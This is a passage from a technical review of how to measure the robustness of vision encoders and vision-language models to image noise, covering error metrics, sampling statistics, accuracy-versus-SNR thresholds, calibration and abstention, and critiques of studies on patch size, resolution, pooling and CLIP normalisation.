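$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_s E(c,s)}{\sum_s R(c,s)}.$$

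For both mCE and RCE, lower values are better, but they can rank the same models in almost opposite order. These are results from Saxena and colleagues for four of their nine models on MMMU-Pro, with Molmo2-8B as the reference:

| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE (rank) | Mean RCE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0% | 85.0% (1st) | 5.2% (5th) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.0% | 89.1% (3rd) | 16.5% (8th) |
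| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5% | 98.9% (6th) | −6.8% (1st) |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 100% (7th) | 1.0% (2nd) |

InternVL3.5-8B makes fewer errors than most of the other models on distorted images, mainly because it makes fewer on clean ones. It also loses more of the benefit it gets from the images, while Qwen3-VL-4B benefits little from them to begin with. Clean accuracy can almost entirely determine the mCE. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B gets 9.3 percent of clean questions wrong and the reference model, Gemma, gets 14.7 percent wrong, a ratio of 63 percent. Qwen3-VL-30B's mCE over all the distortions is 62.9 percent. The mCE is useful for choosing the model with the fewest errors under mild distortion, but it is a poor measure of the damage distortion does.

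Both scores start from average accuracy, which hides how many individual answers changed. A harmful flip is a question that the model answers correctly on the clean image and wrongly on the noisy one. A helpful flip is the reverse. With F⁺ and F⁻ for their shares of all questions,

$$F^{+}=P(\text{right clean, wrong noisy}),\qquad F^{-}=P(\text{wrong clean, right noisy}),$$

and the drop in accuracy is F⁺ − F⁻. At the mildest settings on MMBench, the nine models averaged 1.79 percent harmful and 1.05 percent helpful flips. Accuracy fell by only 0.74 points, although nearly four times as many answers had changed from right to wrong or back. At the strongest settings the figures were 6.33 and 1.78 percent. Helpful flips seldom mean that noise helped the model to see. A model that is close to guessing will sometimes change a wrong guess into a right one.

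### Bench-C: selecting questions by how answers change

Many questions get the same answer at every noise level, and a large number of them in a test makes all models look alike. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built Bench-C to leave such questions out. They took 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, distorted each image in 19 ways at five levels, and recorded the answers of three small VLMs. For each question, model and distortion, they measured how much the answer varied across the five levels. If the model chose option *k* at a share π<sub>*k*</sub> of the levels, and there are *K* options, the variation is

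$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\right).$$

*G* is 0 when the answer never changes. For a question with four options and the answers A, A, A, B, B, *G* is 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.64.

The answers of all three models varied at least somewhat on 1,750 questions. Sui and colleagues then gave each of these questions a second score, for novelty, which measured how far its image and wording were from those of the questions already selected. They kept the 849 questions whose variation and novelty scores added up to more than the average. To check that no single model had determined the outcome, they repeated the selection without each model in turn. Between 705 and 727 of the 849 questions were still selected when they kept the same pool of 1,750, and between 641 and 690 when they also rebuilt the pool.

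The selection makes differences between models easier to see, but accuracy on Bench-C does not describe performance on ordinary questions. *G* also leaves out the clean image. If a model answers correctly on the clean photograph and then gives the same wrong answer at all five levels, the question scores 0, even though the model's performance has clearly degraded. The three models used to select the questions are also all small, and the questions that make their answers unstable may not have the same effect on a much larger model. Leaving out one small model at a time cannot reveal this.

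Bench-C comes with a score of its own, the robustness alignment score, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options. It combines two changes from the clean to the distorted image. One is the change in entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the options and low when one option dominates. The other is the change in the gap between confidence and correctness,

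$$C=\left|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]-p_{\max}\right|,$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the chosen option. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.4 on the noisy one, and 0.4 is still the highest. Accuracy stays the same, but *C* rises from 0.1 to 0.6. *C* also rises if the model was wrong with a confidence of 0.4 and is now wrong with a confidence of 0.9.

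This helps to explain why mild distortion sometimes appears to improve a model. Sui and colleagues found 28 combinations of model and distortion in which the mildest level raised accuracy, and the average alignment score got worse in all 28. Emu3-Chat, for example, gained 0.7 points with the mildest Gaussian noise, with 30 answers changing from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. However, the alignment score requires access to option probabilities, and Sui and colleagues use these to compare a model with itself, because the probabilities of different model families are not on a common scale.

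### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions one could ask, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If the true accuracy is *p*, the typical error with *n* independent questions is the standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Saxena and colleagues used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The standard error is 1.1 points for 869 questions at 88 percent accuracy. For 532 questions at 35 percent, it is 2.1 points, so the 95 percent interval extends about 4 points either way. The team may have scored only 324 MMMU-Pro questions, which would raise that standard error to about 2.6 points. All nine clean accuracies they report for MMMU-Pro match whole numbers of correct answers out of 324, and five of them (31.5, 33.0, 37.3, 40.7 and 42.0 percent) cannot come from 532 questions.

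They fixed the random seeds of their noise, which makes the test repeatable but does not show what other questions or other noise would have given. The fixed seeds therefore do not support their argument that irregular results, such as a smaller drop at a higher noise level, reflect the models and not sampling variance. Fauzan and Surya handled such reversals more carefully, counting all of them and separately counting those larger than two standard errors.

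Fixed seeds do have a benefit, because they allow paired comparisons. The model answers the same questions on clean and noisy images, so only the flips carry information about the drop, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{F^{+}+F^{-}-(F^{+}-F^{-})^2}{n}}.$$

With the average flip rates for the strongest settings on MMBench, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 0.95 points. It would be 1.7 points if the clean and noisy accuracies came from separate sets of questions. McNemar's test uses only the flips. If noise had no effect on accuracy, harmful and helpful flips would be equally likely. At the strongest settings, a typical model has about 55 harmful and 15 helpful flips out of 869 questions, a split that would almost never occur by chance. At the mildest settings it has about 16 and 9, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 23 percent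 of the time.

Comparisons between models should be paired too, with every model tested on the same noisy files. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026), four models answered the same 2,000 questions with blurred images and misleading documents. Up to four questions in their benchmark share an image, so the answers are not independent, since one unclear picture can spoil all four. Basavaraj and Chandel therefore used a bootstrap that repeatedly picks whole images at random from the test set, with replacement, includes all the questions about each one, and recalculates the result to see how much it varies. They also applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. This is important in a large benchmark. For example, nine models and 133 distortion settings make 1,197 comparisons with clean accuracy, and about 60 of them would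 look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if no distortion had any effect.

Repeated noise draws reduce a different part of the error. Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the chance that the model answers question *i* correctly when the noise pattern varies. With *n* questions and *m* noisy versions of each image, the variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{variance of }p_i}{n}+\frac{\text{mean of }p_i(1-p_i)}{n\,m}.$$

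Suppose a model always gets half of 869 questions right and has an even chance on each of the others, depending on the noise. Its true accuracy is 75 percent. One noise draw per image gives a standard error of 1.5 points, and five draws reduce it to 1.0. More draws cannot bring it below 0.85, because the remaining error shrinks only with more questions. Extra draws are most useful at noise levels where accuracy is falling steeply and many answers depend on the draw. At other levels, new questions are a better use of the same budget.

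### An accuracy curve instead of an average

An average over noise levels depends on which levels the tester picked. Fauzan and Surya tested five small VLMs on the five fog levels of ImageNet-C, and accuracy stayed within 5 points of its clean value. They then simulated fog with visibility from 250 metres down to about 2. Accuracy stayed close to its clean value down to about 60 metres, then fell to chance as visibility dropped further. The ImageNet-C levels corresponded to visibility of 55 to 110 metres, well above the 12 to 16 metres at which the models had lost half of their advantage over chance. Noise benchmarks can have the same problem. The strongest Gaussian noise in *VLM-RobustBench* has a sigma of 0.10 on the 0–1 scale, which lies between the two mildest levels of ImageNet-C.

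A better result is a curve of accuracy against SNR that continues until the model does no better than with no image. It has the form

$$A(s)=g+(a-g)\,F(s),$$

where *s* is the SNR in decibels, *a* the clean accuracy, *g* the floor, and *F* a function that rises from 0 to 1 as the noise gets weaker. With well-balanced options the floor is chance. For a benchmark like MMBench, it is the no-image accuracy. A natural threshold is the SNR at which accuracy lies midway between *a* and *g*. If *g* is the no-image accuracy, this is also the point where RCE reaches 50 percent. For Gemma-3-12B on MMBench, that would be an accuracy of about 63 percent.

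Fauzan and Surya found this point by interpolation. Qwen3-VL-2B had a clean accuracy of 99 percent and a chance level of 25 percent, so the midpoint was 62 percent. Accuracy was 74 percent at a visibility of 15.6 metres and 38 percent at 7.8 metres. The midpoint is a third of the way from 74 to 38, which gives a threshold of 12.4 metres on a logarithmic scale. Decibels are already logarithmic, so noise levels can be interpolated directly. If accuracy fell from 74 percent at −6 dB to 38 percent at −9 dB, the threshold would be −7 dB. On a curve this steep, an error of 1.6 points in accuracy shifts the threshold by only about 0.13 dB. If accuracy never falls to the midpoint, the tester can report only that the threshold is beyond the last level tested.

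Thresholds have several definitions, so a report must state which one it uses. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) compares a model with people at judging which of two charts shows a stronger correlation. It fits a smooth curve and sets the threshold at 75 percent correct, midway between chance and perfect for two options. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses the contrast at which a model says "yes" to a faint pattern half the time. That definition is riskier, because a model that tends to say "yes" gets a better threshold without detecting the pattern any better. Jang, McCormack and Tong's threshold of roughly −9 dB for people is for 50 percent correct among 16 categories, so a comparison with a model should use the same categories and percentage.

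A tester can start with noise levels 5 dB apart, add more levels where accuracy falls fastest, and include one set of pure-noise images. The pure-noise images show whether accuracy has reached its floor. They are a better check than leaving out the image, because a model may treat a noisy image and a missing one differently.

### Calibration and the option to say "cannot tell"

In very strong noise, the right response to many questions is that the image is too unclear to answer. Accuracy cannot show whether a model recognises this, but its confidence can. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers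 *n*<sub>*b*</sub> in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\right|.$$

In the thickest fog tested by Fauzan and Surya, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 25 percent of the time, no better than chance. Its average confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the options, was 81 percent, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.56. The confidence it stated in words was higher, at 90 percent. On a subset of the images, instructing the model to give a low number if the image was unclear raised its stated confidence to 96 percent.

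A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. For example, a model that guesses among four options and always reports 25 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated. A second measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are correct. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the AUROC was 0.98 in light fog and 0.53 in the thickest fog. Testers should calculate both measures at each noise level, because in a pooled figure good results in weak noise can hide overconfidence in strong noise.

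The same problem appears in larger models. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests models that take several kinds of input and corrupts one or more of those inputs. It scores accuracy, calibration and how often a model declines to answer, and compares how often models and people decline. As corruption increased, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 70.5 percent, while its average confidence fell only from 99.7 to 98.5 percent. Across the models tested, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 12 and 26 percent when they answered directly, and rose to as much as 37 percent when they reasoned step by step first.

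Some scores combine accuracy and calibration. Basavaraj and Chandel multiply the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps under stress by 1 − ECE. In their test, LLaVA-1.6 kept more of its accuracy than a much smaller LLaVA model but was more overconfident. Both scored 0.36, so the separate figures are more useful than the combined score.

An explicit "cannot tell" option tests the same ability more directly, but its wording affects how often models choose it. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85 percent of the questions, but when the option was "I don't know", it chose that for 53 percent. SmolVLM2 chose the longer wording for 96 percent of the questions on clean images, although it answered 85 percent of them correctly when that option was absent. A high rate of abstention on noisy images therefore has to be compared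 with the rate on clean ones.

A model's abstention rate also needs to be compared with its accuracy at the same noise level. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to yes/no questions. With a noise weight of 75 percent, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81 percent of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78 percent, while four of the other five models almost never did. Abstaining was justified for these two models, which had the lowest accuracy on POPE at that noise level, 60 and 54 percent. Answering was less justified for Qwen3-VL-4B, which had an accuracy of 65 percent but chose "unknown" only 3 percent of the time. Neither Qwen3-VL-32B nor Gemma-3-12B ever chose "unknown" when there was no image.

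To score abstention, testers can report coverage, the share of questions the model answers, together with accuracy on those questions. A single score needs a penalty for wrong answers, because otherwise guessing is never worse than abstaining. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, a model with probability *p* of being right gains by answering only if

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

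A penalty of 1/3 for a wrong answer gives blind guessing among four options an expected score of zero. With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The penalty should reflect how much harm an error would do in the intended use, and the prompt should state it so that the model can take it into account.

The tester can also plot the abstention rate against SNR, find the level at which it has risen halfway from its clean value to 100 percent, and compare that level with the accuracy threshold. If accuracy reaches its midpoint at −7 dB but abstention only at −12 dB, the model mostly answers and is often wrong in the 5 dB between them. In the fog test, with the wording that mentioned the unclear image, four of the five models began to abstain at about the visibility where their accuracy fell, or slightly earlier. Their confidence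 on the same questions, measured from the option probabilities, never fell to its midpoint, even in the thickest fog.

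## Testing vision encoders

In *Machine Vision Therapy* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a large CLIP model's accuracy was 75.8 percent on clean photographs and fell from 69.8 to 30.6 percent over the five levels of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The decibel row shows the contrast SNR of the Gaussian noise after clipping, for an image with a contrast of 0.27.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
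| Contrast SNR | 10.6 dB | 7.0 dB | 3.5 dB | 0.3 dB | −3.2 dB |
| Gaussian noise | 69.8% | 66.7% | 59.7% | 46.9% | 30.6% |
| Shot noise | 70.5% | 64.9% | 57.7% | 43.6% | 32.1% |
| Impulse noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 55.9% | 45.0% | 32.7% |

The midpoint between clean accuracy and guessing among 1,000 categories is 38 percent. Interpolating between levels 4 and 5 gives CLIP a threshold of about −1.6 dB for Gaussian noise.

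### DINOv3 and other current encoders

Siméoni and colleagues tested linear probes on frozen encoders, including SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, and found that DINOv3 had the best result on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C mixes noise with blur, weather effects and compression, so DINOv3 may not be the best on noise alone.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) reports results for speckle noise separately. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, and its noisy version at level 5. Each encoder below has 307 million parameters, and the probe received the average of the last layer's patch vectors.

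| Encoder | Clean | Speckle noise | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 98.8% | 88.4% | 10.4 |
| DINOv2 | 99.0% | 85.3% | 13.7 |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% | 76.2% | 21.9 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 94.9% | 74.5% | 20.4 |

DINOv3 and AIMv2, an encoder trained to predict images piece by piece, differ in accuracy by less than a point on clean images but by 12 points on noisy ones, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to choosing an encoder for noisy images. The noise is fairly mild. In the 32-pixel version of the benchmark, level 5 Gaussian noise has a sigma of only 0.10, or a contrast SNR of about 9 dB. However, these encoders normally take larger images, and enlarging a small image makes averaging within patches less effective.

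The layer that feeds the probe also matters. When Odonnat and colleagues picked the best of all layers and components for each encoder, AIMv2 gained 4.4 points on speckle noise and DINOv3 only 0.5. These gains are upper limits because the researchers made the choice using the test results. In a separate experiment, they trained probes on clean images and tested them on distorted ones, and the best layer moved earlier in the network as the distortion got stronger. Probing only the last layer may therefore underestimate how much information an encoder has kept. Choosing the layer on a separate set of noisy images would avoid inflating the result.

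*DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) describes a DINOv3 model fine-tuned to find the edited regions of forged photographs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pixels that are correct with the share of edited pixels the model finds, fell only from 0.907 to 0.892 at the strongest Gaussian noise tested. This score measures the fine-tuned model's performance on that task, not how well a frozen encoder recognizes objects.

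### A comparison of 1,174 models

None of these results explains why one encoder tolerates noise better than another. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, looked for the reasons in the design of the models. They took 1,174 pretrained models from timm, a public library, and measured each one's ImageNet accuracy with and without Gaussian noise. Sigma varied between 0.2 and 0.44 on the 0–1 scale, which ranges from just above level 3 of ImageNet-C to somewhat beyond level 5. They concluded that four choices make a model more robust:

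- larger patches, or larger filters in the first layer
- lower input resolution
- average pooling instead of max pooling
- supervised training instead of CLIP's training on captions

Their main measure for pretrained models is the change in rank. A model that is 50th on clean images and 20th on noisy ones has a rank change of −30, which they count as a sign of robustness. To justify this, they assume that accuracy falls in a nearly straight line as noise gets stronger. If model *i* starts at accuracy *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and loses ρ<sub>*i*</sub> per unit of noise, it draws level with model *j* at the noise strength

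$$\tau^{*}=\frac{p_i-p_j}{\rho_i-\rho_j}.$$

A model's rank change is then the number of models with steeper losses that it has overtaken, minus the number with gentler losses that have overtaken it.

This count favours models that start low, because they have more models above them to overtake. One model with 32-pixel patches rose from 1,075th place to 569th, the largest improvement that Kim and colleagues highlight, while losing 16.5 points of accuracy. A larger model lost only 10.9 points but fell from 59th to 61st, and it could have gained at most 58 places. The straight-line assumption is also doubtful. In the ImageNet-C results above, CLIP lost about 0.8 points for each 0.01 increase in sigma between levels 1 and 2, but 1.6 points for the same increase between levels 3 and 4.

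Kim and colleagues advise comparing the rank changes of similar models instead of interpreting a single rank change. This helps only if the two models start from similar ranks, and models with different patch sizes usually do not.

### Patch size

One series of models in their results differs only in patch size:

| Patch size | Clean | Noisy | Drop in points | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | 145 → 118 |
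| 16 pixels | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | 257 → 192 |
| 32 pixels | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | 719 → 392 |

The model with the largest patches gains the most places, but it loses the most accuracy and has the lowest accuracy in noise. The same table of supervised models contains nine pairs that differ only by one step in patch size, and the smaller patch gives higher accuracy on noisy images in all nine. Accuracy falls by fewer points with the larger patch in four pairs and by more in five. These results favour small patches for a user who wants correct answers on noisy images.

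The theorem behind the recommendation is sound but covers only part of the problem. It concerns a filter of *k* by *k* weights that smooths the image, meaning that it responds less and less to finer patterns. Let γ(*k*) be the noise power after the filter divided by the noise power before it. Kim and colleagues prove that

$$\gamma(k)\le\frac{C}{k^2},$$

where *C* does not depend on *k*. Doubling the patch size from 16 to 32 would cut the noise to a quarter, or by 6 dB, just as the averaging rule predicts for a plain average.

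The bound does not account for how patch size affects the image content. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers four times the area of a 16-by-16 patch, but the network still represents it with a single vector. A network with small patches can average over neighbouring patches in later layers if that helps, while one with large patches may already have lost the detail. Real models also may not meet the smoothing condition. Kim and colleagues checked it on a plain average and a Gaussian blur, but a trained transformer has hundreds of filters in its first layer and needs some that respond to edges and texture.

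Kim and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, support the theorem better. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. They trained versions with different filter sizes in the first layer on five smaller datasets of pets, everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars. Versions with larger filters were more accurate on noisy images. The results may differ from those for transformers because filters in a convolutional network can overlap, so a larger filter can smooth more without reducing the number of positions at which the network describes the picture.

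### Resolution

The evidence for the claim about resolution is stronger. On clean images, one model with 16-pixel patches had an accuracy of 79.2 percent at 224 pixels per side and 81.1 percent at 384. On noisy images, it was more accurate at the lower resolution, with 62.2 percent at 224 pixels and 60.2 percent at 384. In all 12 pairs of supervised transformers that differ only in resolution, the lower-resolution model loses fewer points to noise, and in nine pairs it is also more accurate on noisy images. Some of those nine differences are tiny, though, including one of only 0.2 points for a small model.

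According to the second theorem, this happens because shrinking an image removes noise. Smoothing an image and then shrinking it by a factor *s* leaves a noise power per pixel of at most a constant divided by *s*². Shrinking from 384 to 224 pixels makes *s* 1.71, which leaves about 34 percent of the noise power, a reduction of 4.7 dB.

The explanation holds only if the noise is in the image before the software shrinks it. If a test adds noise at the model's input size instead, the 384-pixel model receives almost three times as many independent noisy values of the same scene, so it has more values to average over.

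### Pooling

Pooling replaces a small window of values inside a network with a single value, either their average or their maximum. By the averaging rule, the average of *k* values with independent noise has a mean squared error of σ²/*k*. The maximum is biased upwards, because it tends to pick whichever value the noise has raised most. The third theorem limits its mean squared error to

$$\sigma^2\,(2\ln 2k+2).$$

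When nine values are equal before noise is added, their average has a mean squared error of 0.11σ². Their maximum is too high by 1.49σ on average and has a mean squared error of 2.56σ², about 23 times as much. The theorem's bound is looser, at 7.8σ². If one value is far above the others, the maximum is that value plus its noise, so its mean squared error is σ².

The experiment is convincing because Kim and colleagues varied only the pooling near the input of a ResNet-50. They trained each version five times and tested it on images with a noise sigma between 0.1 and 0.22.

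| Noisy test images | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 49.3% |
| Everyday objects | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 51.2% |

The difference for birds is smaller than the variation between training runs. In a related version of the network, average pooling raised accuracy on noisy aircraft from 31.5 to 44.8 percent but raised clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. Replacing the pooling in deeper layers as well added little. The finding is of limited use for the vision transformers in CLIP and DINOv2, which contain no max pooling.

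### CLIP and its input constants

For the fourth claim, Kim and colleagues compared eight transformers with the same patch size and resolution. Four had supervised training, and four were CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Under noise, all the supervised models rose in the ranking and all the CLIP models fell. The two groups' accuracy losses overlapped, with the supervised models losing 10.6 to 20.9 percentage points (15.4 on average) and the CLIP models 14.9 to 18.2 (16.5 on average). The clearest evidence against CLIP comes from two models with nearly equal accuracy on clean images. Noise reduced the supervised model's accuracy from 85.1 to 74.5 percent and the CLIP model's from 85.3 to 67.1 percent.

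Kim and colleagues trace CLIP's weakness on noisy images to the constants its image processor uses to normalise each colour. CLIP divides by about 0.27, while the supervised models in this comparison divide by 0.5, a convention from an older network called Inception. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on pet photographs with different constants, then tested them on noisy photographs. One CLIP model's accuracy on these was 54.0 percent with CLIP's constants and 75.6 percent with the Inception constants. Its accuracy on clean images rose much less, from 90.5 to 92.8 percent. Across six CLIP models, the gain on noisy images ranged from 6.5 to 21.6 points. A third set of constants, with divisors of about 0.225, gave all six models their lowest accuracy on noisy images.

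This is good evidence that the constants matter when someone fine-tunes CLIP with this procedure. The proposed reason is less certain. Suppose that a network's output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its normalised input. Adding noise η to the pixels changes the normalised input by η divided by the constant, so

$$\|F(x+\eta)-F(x)\|\le\frac{L}{s_{\min}}\,\|\eta\|,$$

where *F* is the network together with the normalisation, and *s*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest of the three divisors. For CLIP it is 0.261. With the same *L*, the bound for CLIP is 0.5/0.261 = 1.91 times as high as with the Inception constants.

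A model with a higher upper bound does not necessarily respond more strongly to noise, because the bound limits only the worst possible change, and the typical change from random noise may be far below it in both models. The division also increases the picture's contrast by the same factor as the noise, so the SNR stays the same. *L* may also differ between the models. If the divisor changed from 0.261 to 0.5, multiplying the first layer's weights by 1.91 and adjusting its offsets would cancel the change exactly. The new network would give the same output for every image, but its *L* would be 1.91 times as high.

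The supervised models are a further problem for this explanation. If the divisor itself made a network sensitive, CLIP's constants should hurt their results too. But when Kim and colleagues switched two of them from the Inception constants to CLIP's, they lost only 1.0 and 0.7 points on the noisy pets. Even with the Inception constants, OpenAI's original CLIP model reached only 77.3 percent, compared with 89.2 and 92.6 percent for the two supervised models. Something other than the constants must account for the remaining gap.

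Fine-tuning itself may be the cause, because larger input values produce larger updates to the first layer's weights, which could damage more of what CLIP learned in pretraining. The aircraft results fit this idea. With the Inception constants, one CLIP model's accuracy was 20 points higher on noisy aircraft images and 12 points higher on clean ones, so fine-tuning had gone better in general. A direct test would change the constants, rescale the first layer to cancel the change, and then fine-tune. The rescaled network would start out with the same responses to every image as the original, so if accuracy in noise still rose, the cause would be the scale of the inputs during training.

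Kim and colleagues looked for other causes by replacing parts of a CLIP model with parts of a supervised one. Replacing a single set of weights raised accuracy on noisy pet images from 58.4 to at most 63.8 percent, a smaller gain than changing the constants gave. CLIP's training data or method may still be a cause, because combining parts of two networks can itself cause errors. For example, replacing the second block reduced accuracy on clean pet images to 41 percent. They also found that an extra normalisation layer inside CLIP helped with noisy images.

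These results don't justify changing the normalization constants for a frozen CLIP encoder. Its weights were trained on inputs at the original scale, and the gains came after fine-tuning.

### How far noise moves an embedding

A tester can also examine embeddings directly, without labels or a classifier. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, did this for four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders with nine kinds of distortion, including Gaussian noise. They distorted each image at five evenly spaced strengths and scaled every embedding to length 1, which places all embeddings on the surface of a sphere. Their measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of an image and its distorted versions:

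$$r=\min_{c}\max_{k}\|f(x_k)-c\|.$$

Here *f*(*x*<sub>*k*</sub>) is the embedding of version *k*, and *c* is the centre of the ball. A radius of 0 means the distortion did not change the embedding. The radius reaches its maximum of 1 when the embeddings spread evenly around the sphere. For two embeddings, the ball's diameter is the distance between them, so a cosine similarity of 0.98 gives a radius of 0.1.

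A simpler measure uses only the lowest cosine similarity between any two versions, but it can understate the spread. For example, three embeddings at equal angles around a circle are as spread out as three can be, and their radius is 1, but they score only 0.75 on the simpler measure's scale from 0 to 1.

The radius predicts the loss of accuracy fairly well. Across the nine distortions, its correlation with the average loss on ImageNet was 0.92 for CLIP and 0.89 for DINOv2. The simpler measure's correlations were 0.91 and 0.89, so the radius adds little in practice. With only nine points, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.92 is wide, from about 0.66 to 0.98. Most of the nine distortions are also not noise.

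For Gaussian noise, Liu and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over the noise levels:

| Encoder and images | Clean | Noisy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 68.4% | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 86.6% | 85.7% | 0.9 |
| CLIP, food photographs | 92.0% | 86.6% | 5.4 |
| DINOv2, food photographs | 94.1% | 89.7% | 4.4 |

DINOv2 loses less on both sets, but training method is not the only difference between the encoders. The DINOv2 encoder has almost four times as many parameters, and it used a linear probe trained on labelled pictures, while CLIP classified zero-shot. A better-matched comparison uses DINOv2 and CLIP encoders with 304 million parameters each. DINOv2 again did better under Gaussian noise, with a smaller radius on every dataset. It did worse under defocus blur, where its radius on ImageNet was 0.146, against 0.108 for CLIP.

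Radii from different encoders are hard to compare because the effect of a shift depends on how far apart the categories are in each encoder. A radius of 0.1 may be harmless in one encoder and cause many errors in another. The radius also can't show whether noise has removed information or shifted all the images in the same way, but a probe trained on noisy images can.

A small radius can even indicate failure. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP solely to make the embeddings of JPEG-compressed images match those of the originals. The average radius fell to 0.01, but zero-shot accuracy also fell, to 0.16 percent, which is close to guessing. This can happen because an encoder can meet the training goal by giving every image almost the same embedding. When they also trained the encoder to preserve the original embeddings of clean images, accuracy stayed at 68.0 percent.

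A useful encoder must also respond to a faint signal. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 45 models. It measured each model's response as the angle between its embedding of a plain grey field and its embedding of a field with faint stripes or a faint random texture. Encoders tended to be less sensitive to low contrast than people, and none matched the way human sensitivity varies between coarse and fine patterns. The models agreed better with people on how strongly one pattern hides another, and DINOv2 was the most similar to human vision overall. Detecting low contrast and seeing one pattern through another both matter in extreme noise, which hides the picture and, after clipping, also reduces its contrast.

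### How close these tests come to extreme noise

The published noise levels become comparable when converted to the contrast SNR after clipping, again for an image with a contrast of 0.27:

| Test | Sigma, 0–1 scale | Contrast SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.02 to 0.10 | 22.6 to 8.6 dB |
| Kim and colleagues, smaller datasets | 0.10 to 0.22 | 8.6 to 1.8 dB |
| Huang and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 0.08 to 0.38 | 10.6 to −3.2 dB |
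| Kim and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.44 | 2.6 to −4.6 dB |
| Sigma 255, for comparison | 1.00 | −12.4 dB |

The embedding results all come from mild noise. Even at the strongest setting, the image has about seven times the power of the noise. The pooling and normalisation experiments also stay above a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. Only the ImageNet tests of Kim and colleagues and the upper levels of ImageNet-C reach the extreme range, and their strongest noise is still about 8 and 9 dB, respectively, below a sigma of 255. Lu and colleagues reached that level, but with encoders pretrained on noisy images.

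Extrapolating from the milder noise levels to heavier noise would be risky. CLIP lost 6 points between clean images and 10.6 dB, then another 39 points by −3.2 dB, so a line fitted to the first part would have missed most of the drop. The ranking of designs could also change. Small patches do better between 2.6 and −4.6 dB, where much fine detail survives, but their advantage may shrink once noise hides that detail. Testing the same pairs of models at −8 and −12 dB would show whether it does, without any new training.

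## Testing models that answer questions about images

VLMs differ widely in how well they handle noise. In VLM-RobustBench, strong shot noise lowers the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-12B by 12.9 points and that of Qwen3-VL models by 5.1 points on average. However, the benchmark covers only a small part of the extreme noise range.

### The design of VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues built the benchmark from 49 distortions, including noise, blur, weather effects, compression, resizing and rotation. They applied 42 of these at three strengths, called low, mid and high. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. Every model answers the same questions from MMBench and MMMU-Pro at each setting, with clean images, and with no image. Each image has the same noise pattern for all models.

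Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, for the version of their paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The main findings match those of an earlier version, which covered 11 open models. The per-family figures below come from nine of those 11, which have 4 to 30 billion parameters and answer directly with a letter.

### How strong the noise is

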